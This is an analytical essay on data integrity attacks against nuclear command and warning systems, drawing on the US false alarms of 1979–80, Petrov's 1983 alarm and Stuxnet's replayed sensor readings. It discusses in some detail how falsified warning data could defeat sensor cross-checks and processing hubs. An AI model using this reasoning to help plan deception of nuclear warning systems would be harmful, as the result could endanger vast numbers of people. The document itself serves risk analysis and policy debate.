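# Data integrity attacks on nuclear command systems, and whether they are the least well-addressed escalation risk

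## Nuclear command systems and the difference between corrupting data and destroying it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, command posts and procedures that warn a country's leaders of attack and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. The US system grew piece by piece from the radar lines of the 1950s. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the system's central requirement as "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever has happened to the network, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order.

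An adversary can interfere with a nuclear command system in two broad ways. A destructive attack disables equipment, erases data or cuts a link, so the system loses a function. A data integrity attack alters or inserts information while the system appears to work normally, so people keep trusting it when they should not.

Computer security specialists sort such harms by three properties of information. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read it. Integrity means it remains as its legitimate source produced it, with nothing altered, removed or invented. Availability means it reaches its users when they need it. A spy who copies a war plan breaches confidentiality, a bomb on a radar station ends availability, and a false missile track on a commander's display is a failure of integrity. A network can have excellent availability and poor integrity at the same time if everything arrives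 promptly but some of it is untrue. The "always" half of the American requirement depends mostly on availability, while the "never" half depends much more on integrity.

### From sensor to president and back

A warning starts when American infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine during the boost phase, the first minutes of powered flight. Radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom pick up the missile later, in mid-flight. A processing system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the satellite and radar data into a judgement of whether an attack is under way. It relies on dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", usually infrared and radar. The reasoning is that a fault or trick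 that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to also produce a matching radar echo.

The assessment goes to NORAD (the joint US-Canadian command for air and missile warning), US Strategic Command in Omaha and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. If the threat looks real, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. The commander of Strategic Command explains the options. Advisers may give the president their views, but the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that they must then transmit and carry out whatever order the president gives.

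*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline in minutes for these steps in response to an incoming Russian missile. Blair was a former missile launch officer, and his timeline is unofficial.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's exhaust and transmits the data to warning teams at several command centres |
| 4 | The teams report their first level of confidence: none, medium or high |
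| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The commander of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; the teams confirm the attack and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
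| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |

The president has about seven minutes to think, but the order in which the sensors report matters more for data integrity. On Blair's figures, a president could learn of an attack one to eleven minutes before radar provides any evidence, and until then the warning rests on satellites alone. The radar evidence arrives two to seven minutes before the decision. Dual phenomenology, the checking of satellite warnings against radar, therefore happens before the order, but late, after a senior officer has briefed the president on how many Russians each option would kill.

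Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, give a stricter account, in which the US system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The two accounts may be compatible if the early call to the president counts as provisional, but public sources do not settle this. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, the first ballistic missile radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, and satellites made launch on warning a more robust option in the early 1970s. During the extra minutes of warning that satellites added, they are the only kind of sensor detecting the attack.

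The order travels back as a message about half the length of a tweet, straight to submarines, silos and bombers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risk, a president who later discovers a false alarm cannot countermand the order. The message contains authentication codes, which the crews compare with codes they hold. These codes protect better against forged orders than against mistakes by people entitled to send them. Blair wrote that he personally knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

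Warning data has no full equivalent of those codes. Cryptography can prove that a message came from a particular satellite, but not that there was a missile. The system depends on the second sensor, and on people willing to doubt the first, to establish whether there was one.

These minutes apply only to a scenario in which the United States fires its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. In other situations, Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. The United Kingdom normally keeps its patrolling missile submarine at "several days" notice to fire, according to Chatham House, the London policy institute, though a government could shorten that in a crisis. If a false report reached a British prime minister, there would therefore usually be days to discover that it was false.

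### A damaged radar as the visible contrast

In May 2024 a drone damaged an early-warning radar station at Armavir, in south-western Russia. The station has two Voronezh-DM radars with a range of about 6,000 kilometres. A Planet Labs satellite image showed debris around one of the radar buildings, and The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* described the strike as apparently the first of its kind on a site linked to Russia's strategic defence. The Arms Control Association dates the attack to 22 May, and the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL dates it to 23 May. A second strike, on a radar at Orsk, is less certain. RFE/RL reported a Ukrainian official's claim that a drone had flown 1,800 kilometres to hit it, but Russia did not immediately confirm this.

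The operators of the Armavir radar must have noticed the damage, and within days anyone with access to a commercial satellite image could see it too. Corrupted data leaves no such visible evidence. Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis, whose 2018 study of nuclear cybersecurity was summarised by the World Economic Forum, observe that a state may not know whether anyone has attacked its systems, and that this doubt could affect its decisions about deterrence. A destructive cyberattack falls between the two, because operators can see that a server has failed but still mistake the attack for an ordinary fault.

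Nobody looks for a culprit until they know there was an attack, so hidden data corruption can delay attribution indefinitely. Attribution was quick at Armavir, where Bloomberg News' *Ukraine Says It Struck Anti-Missile Defense Radar in Russia* (2024) quoted a person in Ukrainian intelligence who claimed the strike that same week, before Russia had commented. But quick attribution is an advantage of drone strikes more than of destructive attacks in general. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks could harass parts of NC3 and leave a trail to the wrong attacker. That problem arises whether the attack destroys systems or falsifies data.

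Backups are the standard protection against destruction. If the power fails, a generator starts, and if the Pentagon's command centre falls silent, Omaha or an airborne command post can take over. Because of such backups, Schneider (2026), a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that cyberattacks on a facility's electricity, cooling or hard drives are unlikely to disable it for long. An ordinary backup does very little against corruption, because a copy of falsified data is also false and a spare link delivers it just as quickly. An independent source can help, because its data can contradict the falsified data. Schneider accepts that with many sensors, software should in theory be able to identify and discard reports that do not fit. She is concerned about the processing hubs where the reports come together. If data were altered there after the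 comparison, commanders would receive a false report that all the sensors appeared to support.

Duration is harder to generalise about. A wrecked radar stays out of service until crews repair it, but a command facility that loses power may be running again soon, leaving an attacker little time to exploit the outage. Corrupted data can mislead its users until someone finds it, which could take a very long time in a targeting database or an intelligence archive. A false warning of missile attack is exposed within half an hour of the supposed launch, when no warheads arrive. On Blair's schedule, though, the deception would have to last only about seventeen minutes.

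The two kinds of attack also differ in how the victim responds. After a destructive attack, leaders know they are missing information, and they can respond to that real loss by switching to a backup, waiting, or raising the alert level. After a successful integrity attack, they respond to something the attacker made up. If the input is a false attack warning, staff cause damage by following the procedure correctly.

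Visible attacks also risk escalation. In a report that the Arms Control Association cited, an unnamed US official worried that damage to Russia's warning radars could hurt strategic stability between Moscow and Washington. US defence officials have told Congress that they consider attacks on American NC3 highly escalatory. The Armavir strike also illustrates entanglement, the use of the same equipment for nuclear and conventional missions. Bloomberg's source called the radar a tactical military target, RFE/RL wrote that it provided air-defence coverage of occupied Crimea, and The War Zone treated it as part of Russia's nuclear warning system. All three descriptions can be true of the same radar, but a Russian officer deciding what the strike meant would have had to choose between them.

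### Two harms and three routes to nuclear use

Corrupted data can make leaders believe an attack is happening when it is not, or miss a real one. It can also destroy trust in accurate data. Schneider argues that operators who learn that one feed is false may come to distrust everything the system produces, especially if they do not understand the algorithms that process the data. Unal and Lewis likewise hold that decision-makers cannot rely on a compromised system. Decision-makers might then ignore a real warning or, fearing that they cannot detect an attack, put forces on higher alert and delegate launch authority in advance to lower-level commanders.

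Corrupted data misleads people only while the corruption stays hidden. Discovering it corrects their false beliefs but can also make them distrust the system. Even without an attack, a convincing claim to have breached the system might be enough to cause that distrust.

Schneider distinguishes three ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear use. Deliberate escalation occurs when a state chooses nuclear use as part of its strategy, for instance because it is losing a conventional war or believes it can strike first and escape retaliation. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side in a conventional war misreads the other's actions, for instance by mistaking a strike on a shared radar for preparation for a nuclear attack. Accidental use occurs without any authorised leader choosing it, through a failed safeguard or a misunderstood order.

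A launch on false warning doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It is not strictly accidental, because the president chose it. If no conventional war is under way, it is not strictly inadvertent either, and it was not part of a strategy. The literature classifies such launches inconsistently. Unal and Lewis describe launches that result from reliance on false information as inadvertent. Schneider groups manipulated data with the inadvertent route when she surveys other scholars, but with accidental use in her own conclusions, where she ranks attacks on data as the most dangerous kind. This matters when comparing risk estimates, because two authors may classify the same event differently.

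### Two claims, and why the evidence is indirect

The proposition that data integrity attacks are the least well-addressed escalation risk claims both that these attacks are especially dangerous and that they are especially neglected. The first claim requires that someone could carry them out, that they would go unnoticed for long enough, and that leaders would act on the corrupted data. The second needs separate evidence, because governments may work hard on a grave danger or sensibly ignore a small one. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034, so the system as a whole is not neglected. However, that total does not show how much will go towards keeping its data accurate compared with keeping it running after an attack.

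Direct evidence on either claim is scarce. Saltini and colleagues note that significant portions of NC3 remain classified, and outsiders disagree about its size. Chatham House counts as many as 160 US systems, while the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250. Unal and Lewis doubt that nuclear-armed governments will be open about their cyber weaknesses, in public or with each other. Integrity attacks are especially hard to document because the victim of a fully successful one would not know about it. No government has publicly confirmed that its nuclear warning data was deliberately corrupted, which could mean that it has never happened, that it was kept secret, or that nobody noticed.

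Public analysis therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. Accidental false alarms involve real warning crews and real consequences, but no adversary who adapts to the checks. Industrial sabotage involves such an adversary, but no missiles or presidential decisions. Mathematical results can establish when false data will pass a given test, provided that the system under attack resembles the model. Experiments on how people treat bad advice from a machine don't impose a thirty-minute deadline.

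## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In 1979, American warning officers often held conference calls about missiles that turned out to pose no threat. When a sensor detected something unusual, four command posts joined the call: NORAD in Colorado, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, its alternate site in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of call. In a missile display conference, duty officers reviewed a detection together. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started early steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference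 would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore discussed a possible threat about every five days in 1979, and every two or three days in the first half of 1980. The number of threat assessments is uncertain because *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, includes an alarm on 6 June 1980 that the senators leave out. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below the level of a threat assessment, so the senators are probably right. Their figures stop at the end of June 1980, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that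 false events had continued.

Most of these calls had a physical cause. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling piece of old rocket for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, got the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), it made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left. Equipment that reports a missile without detecting anything is closer to a data integrity attack. NORAD spokesmen thought such false reports occurred two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no records of them before June 1980.

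### A test attack on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack because a simulated attack, used to test its computers, had crossed into the live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo that Odom passed to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the National Security Archive puts the number at 1,400 ballistic missiles.

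At first, NORAD's staff could not tell that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the emergency airborne command post, a Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the president was not on board.

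Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces also went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on their highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, and the Arms Control Association also describes a full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. His version deserves more weight because he had the best access to the facts and was writing within two weeks of the event, but it doesn't deserve complete trust because he was also drafting reassuring lines for Congress and the press.

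Officers exposed the error using data that had not passed through NORAD's computer. The warning satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD. Within sixty seconds, officers there could see that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and that the radars had found no missiles. By Brown's account, the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the first test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

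Nobody established exactly how the test data got through. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and an internal letter left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown still assured Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat.

False warnings occurred again four months later, on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a radar computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and transmitted test data as live. Crews recognised both errors immediately. They had good reason to on 6 March, since NORAD had told all users about the test 72 hours in advance.

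### A failing chip, June 1980

NORAD sent a continuous message to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Which digits changed and which command posts received them varied at random.

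At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where officers saw no missiles. SAC's duty controller still ordered the alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. SAC's screen then showed land-based missiles, and some time later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched ones.

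By then all the command posts were convinced that the data was wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference anyway, to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standard procedure, an airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. Carter saw a fact sheet on the incident two days later, as Brzezinski (1980) noted when he sent a copy to the Pentagon.

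According to Hart and Goldwater, officers rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD's timeline, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, mentions sudden jumps to counts such as 200 and 2,000.

The fault arose after NORAD's analysis. NORAD's officers could report that their own screens were clear, but they could not see the messages their system was sending. Schneider's concern about processing hubs applies here, because correct sensor data went in and false warnings came out. SAC could only partly bypass the hub, since it received satellite and coastal radar data directly but got data from the large northern radars that would track land-based missiles only through NORAD. If a false warning of a land-based attack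 had come with false radar tracks, SAC could have checked it against satellite data but would have had no independent radar data.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Brown later told Carter that the suspect chip had not failed again in tests, so nobody proved that it caused the warnings, though it probably did.

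Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that the forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right if the senators meant a nuclear launch and GAO meant aircraft taking off.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

In the Soviet case, the error came from the sensor itself. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite warning system raised a nuclear false alarm, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged its launch warnings false. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected off high clouds, which the system classified as heat from rocket engines.

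The evidence on the 1983 Soviet alarm is much thinner than for the American alarms. The usual explanation of Petrov's decision rests on interviews he gave years later, in which he recalled that the system had reported only a handful of missiles, too few for a first strike, and that he did not yet trust it. It is unclear what orders, if any, Soviet forces received, or what the ground radars had shown by the time he decided. The case is good evidence that an officer can reject a warning from his own satellites, but it does little to establish which technical check would have caught the error if he had believed it.

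Petrov also made his decision at a time when an attack already seemed possible, which made the alarm more believable. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret American review in 1990 concluded the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

### How much a second alarm is worth

Odom had reasoned similarly in June 1978, after a radar's computer error set off a threat assessment conference. He told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) that an attack had looked very unlikely from the beginning because that radar came near the end of the warning sequence, so other sensors should already have reported any approaching missiles.

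Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this kind of reasoning into arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way in a given hour, and *f* the probability that a warning system raises a false alarm in that hour. If the system never misses a real attack, then after an alarm the probability of an attack is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

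With invented values of one in a million for *p* and one in a thousand for *f*, a billion such hours would contain about 1,000 attacks, all of which would set off the alarm, and about a million false alarms. A single alarm would therefore have about a 0.1% chance of being real.

If a second system were just as good and its errors were independent of the first's, both would raise a false alarm in the same hour only one time in a million, or about 1,000 times in the billion hours. Real attacks would also set off both systems 1,000 times, so two alarms together would mean a 50% chance of attack.

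If both systems instead took their data from one feed, and corruption in that feed caused the false alarms, both would be wrong at the same time. There would again be a million false double alarms, and the probability of a real attack would fall back to about 0.1%. An officer who believed the systems were independent would overestimate that probability by a factor of about five hundred.

In a crisis, the probability of attack before any alarm might be one in a thousand instead of one in a million:

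| Evidence | Quiet hour | Crisis hour |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms from one corrupted feed | 0.1% | 50% |

The error is smaller in a crisis but more dangerous. A president who knows there is an even chance of a false alarm has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, but one who believes the attack is 99.9% certain to be real may see no reason to wait.

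Deliberate corruption would widen the gap further. Someone planting false data might well choose to do it during a crisis, whereas a chip is no more likely to fail then. If the chance of a corrupted feed in the crisis hour were one in ten, two alarms from that feed would mean only about a 1% chance of attack, but the officers would see exactly the same screens as in the 99.9% case.

The false-alarm rate in the example is at least in a realistic range. The 78 possible-threat conferences of 1979 average one every 112 hours, and four threat assessments in eighteen months average about one every 3,300 hours. The probability of attack is a guess, because there are no past attacks to estimate it from. The example also assumes that the systems never miss an attack, so a sensor that detects nothing would prove that there is none. A real sensor can fail, or an attacker might suppress its data.

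In 1979, it would have been easy to mistake several displays of the same feed for independent confirmation. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, observes that the warning appeared in more than one place, so it did not look like a local glitch. But the command posts were all displaying output from the same NORAD computer, so their agreement was no evidence that the attack was real. Agreement between separate sensors is better evidence, although it too has formal limits if an attacker can corrupt enough of them.

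### Would the same checks catch an attacker?

It is fair to say that crews caught the June 1980 error because the data looked wrong, and that a competent attacker would make it look right. The missile counts were random and differed between command posts, unlike what a real attack would be expected to produce. Someone who controlled the outgoing messages could have sent every post the same plausible numbers. GAO later found that NORAD and the other command posts processed warning data differently, so their assessments might differ even in a real attack, and disagreement between screens was therefore never a reliable sign of false data.

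The November 1979 warning doesn't fit the argument as well. The false data came from a test scenario built to represent an attack, and Wright describes the result as unmistakably an all-out strike. Brown wrote of "many quickly identifiable anomalies", but his examples are all mismatches between NORAD's display and the sensors. The picture was convincing, yet officers rejected it within minutes. To defeat the check against the sensors, an attacker would have had to falsify the satellite and radar data going directly to the other command posts so that it matched the false display.

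That would be much harder than corrupting one computer, though in the first minutes, when the warning rests on satellites alone, an attacker would not have to corrupt the radar data as well. The 1983 alarm shows that satellites themselves can produce false launch reports, which a direct line to them would also deliver. After the 1980 alarms, the Joint Chiefs ordered commanders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. The order guarded against a repeat of the June 1980 error, but it also made the direct sensor data a more valuable target.

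The people involved were cautious as well. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the November warning was very probably false. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounts in his memoirs how Odom woke Brzezinski with a report of about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski waited for confirmation before telephoning Carter. A minute before he meant to call, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed this story in November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better with Brzezinski being woken, since the June alarm began at 2:26 in the morning.

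According to Gates, Brzezinski was waiting for a second source to confirm the attack, but he was already convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. If a corrupted feed had supplied both sources, he would have received that confirmation.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officials might have been more nervous if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Such a coincidence was quite possible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One missile's early track was so unusual that its possible impact points included the tip of Oregon. Odom reported in a memo published by the National Security Archive that SAC changed its readiness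 and the airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka. If the false counts had appeared that night, officers checking them against the sensors would have found real missiles in flight.

These cases are also a biased sample. We know about them partly because people rejected the warnings in time, whereas few people might have been left to study a false warning that led to nuclear war. The three successes show that human judgement sometimes works, but not how often it would work against an attacker who had studied these cases.

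An attacker might not need to convince a president. In 1979 three minutes of test data led the US to launch fighters and a command aircraft, and in 1980 a few wrong digits led nuclear bomber crews to start their engines. The Soviet Union could have detected both responses. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained secretly to Carter that the 1979 alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a US defence official could only hope that the Soviet system had similar safeguards.

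An attacker could also use false data to hide a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noted an air of confusion at the command posts on 3 June, even after officers had decided that the data was wrong. They asked, but did not answer, whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a series of erroneous reports. In that situation, the officers' readiness to dismiss a strange warning, which had served them well in June 1980, would have helped the attacker.

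## Stuxnet and the recorded readings shown to operators

Unlike the false alarms of 1979 to 1983, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was the work of an adversary. From about 2007 to 2010, attackers used malware now known as Stuxnet to damage the plant's machinery. They designed it to hide the sabotage by showing operators normal readings, which made it both a destructive attack and a data integrity attack. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) collects two newspaper reports that attributed the operation to the United States and Israel.

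A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate lighter uranium from heavier. Natanz ran its centrifuges in cascades of 164, arranged in 15 stages. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an old and fragile design, and up to a tenth of the machines failed in an ordinary year. Iran therefore added a protection system that closed the valves around a centrifuge when it began to vibrate, so the rest of the cascade could keep running. If closing the valves raised the gas pressure in a stage too much, an exhaust valve opened to release it.

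### A loop of 21 seconds

The earlier version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), written by a control-system security specialist who analyzed the code, gives the fullest account of how it worked. The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and the automatic alarms for as long as the attack lasted. The plant's control program kept running, but it was working from the recorded data, and its commands no longer reached the valves.

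Meanwhile the malware closed the valves around most of the centrifuges in up to six cascades, but gas kept flowing in. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, the malware could wait up to two hours for the pressure to change, and its code was designed for a rise to five times the normal level. At that pressure the gas could turn solid inside the spinning rotor and unbalance it.

The loop of recorded readings would not have been enough by itself, because each stage had a separate pressure controller that operated the exhaust valve. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware recalibrated these controllers to treat any pressure as normal. If he is right, the attackers also corrupted a second device measuring the same gas, which is why it did not raise the alarm.

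The later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead. It raised their target speed from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it lowered the target almost to zero and raised it again, over fifty minutes. The rotors may not have had time to reach those speeds, but they could break just by passing through certain speeds at which they vibrate.

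Most people know Stuxnet through a *New York Times* comparison, which Schneier quotes in *More Stuxnet News*: the malware played back normal readings like a recorded security tape in a bank heist. Langner says only the valve attack did this. In his analysis, the speed attack suspended the control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. A healthy rotor turns at a constant speed, so a frozen number would have looked right. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, however, describes the later version as recording normal speeds and playing them back to the monitoring software.

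An operator would have seen much the same thing either way, but the difference matters for judging how hard such deception is, because freezing a constant value takes far less skill than imitating a changing pressure. Neither analysis establishes what the screens at Natanz showed. Langner could not find the monitoring software in question in photographs and video of the control rooms.

### Why the engineers could not find the cause

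The staff could see that centrifuges were breaking, and they replaced them. Zetter (2011), a journalist who investigated the case, reports that workers replaced between 1,000 and 2,000 in a few months, when about 800 a year would have been normal. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noticed the high rate in January 2010. According to Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day*, the inspectors did not know the cause, and apparently the Iranian technicians did not either.

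An engineer investigating a run of failures could have found the abnormal pressure or speed if the readings had been accurate. Because the readings looked normal, the likely explanations were bad parts, poor assembly or incompetent staff, all of which were believable at Natanz. One official told David Sanger, the *New York Times* reporter who described the operation in 2012, that the purpose was "to make them feel stupid". Sanger said in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that the Iranians fired people and took centrifuges out of service while they tried to work out what was wrong.

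The attackers also seem to have limited the damage on purpose. Langner points out that the valve attack monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before causing catastrophic damage, which Iranian engineers could have diagnosed fairly easily. He thinks the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they broke early, though not necessarily during an attack. If a rotor cracked a week later, the readings from that moment would have been genuine, so checking them would not have revealed the attack.

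There was other evidence in the plant. Langner thinks that staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection. An engineer who deliberately disturbed the process might have noticed that the readings did not respond, but would have needed a reason to try. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) found that Natanz used more uranium gas than it should have for its output during most of 2007, and again from late 2008. The malware could not alter the uranium accounts behind this finding, which came from IAEA reports. But incompetent operation could also have caused the excess, and the Institute could not tell whether that or the malware was responsible.

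### Found through computers that kept restarting

In June 2010 a client in Iran asked VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian anti-virus company, why its computers kept crashing and restarting. People first took the problem for an ordinary conflict between Windows programs, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *How much do you know about Stuxnet?* (2024). Sergey Ulasen of VirusBlokAda found the malware. Langner argues that the later version of Stuxnet was much easier to notice because its developers made it spread aggressively between Windows computers. It eventually infected roughly 100,000 of them worldwide.

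The earlier version, with the 21-second loop, stayed hidden much longer. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec, reports that somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. No anti-virus company understood what it was until Symantec identified it more than five years later. Langner doubts that anyone would ever have found it if the later version had not attracted attention.

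Nothing in the public record suggests that the false readings gave Stuxnet away. But Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in November 2010 that vigilant staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that in 2010 the team had done no tests of its own and was following what outside researchers published.

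### How much did the operation achieve?

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. They called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not confirm that the plant used the motor-control equipment the malware targeted. They also found that enriched uranium production rose significantly over the same months, although it stayed well below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve.

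Sanger reported an official internal estimate that the attack had delayed Iran by eighteen months to two years, and added that some outside experts thought Iran had recovered fairly quickly. Langner's own estimate is two years, but he writes in the same paper that the outcome is unclear because nobody knows how many controllers the malware infected. In a post two years earlier, Langner (2011) wrote that he could not say whether the objects that inspectors' cameras recorded leaving the plant were damaged centrifuges or "oversize soda cans".

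The production figures are the firmest evidence here. They rule out a collapse but cannot show how much Iran would have produced without the sabotage. Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010, more than the 4,000 it was running, so even a much more destructive attack might not have delayed it for longer. Lindsay, a political scientist, concluded in a 2013 article on Stuxnet that weapons like it are so complex to build that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think.

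Stuxnet's code is strong evidence that it was built to deceive, since it contains a working method of feeding false readings to operators and alarms, but evidence of what the deception achieved is weak. The loop of recorded readings belongs to the earlier version, whose effects are the least certain. Symantec said that the later version still contained the valve attack in disabled form. Langner disputed this in 2011 but accepted it by 2013.

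### Natanz and a missile warning centre

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the attackers infected contractors, who probably carried the malware in unknowingly on their laptops and memory sticks. Isolation therefore doesn't rule out an integrity attack on a warning system, though it would make one slower and more expensive. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command systems and controlling them covertly "cannot be overstated", but he still thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to do it.

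Isolation also caused the attackers a problem. Langner found that they had no technical means of calling off the attack once it was in the controllers. At Natanz, the result was more broken centrifuges. Malware in a warning system that could not be called off might act in a different crisis from the one its designers had in mind.

McDonald and colleagues date the start of Stuxnet's development to as early as November 2005, two years before the first known copy. Langner concludes that the attackers must have tested the malware on a working cascade with real uranium gas, because an empty centrifuge would behave differently. The valve attack was so specific to the plant that changing the number of centrifuges in a cascade would have made it useless.

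An attacker preparing a false missile warning would need similar knowledge of the equipment, and would also have to predict how officers and a president would respond, with no equivalent of a test cascade to check the prediction. The attackers at Natanz could also try again the next month if the results were disappointing. A false warning would probably have to succeed the first time, because a failed attempt would prompt investigators to look for the source.

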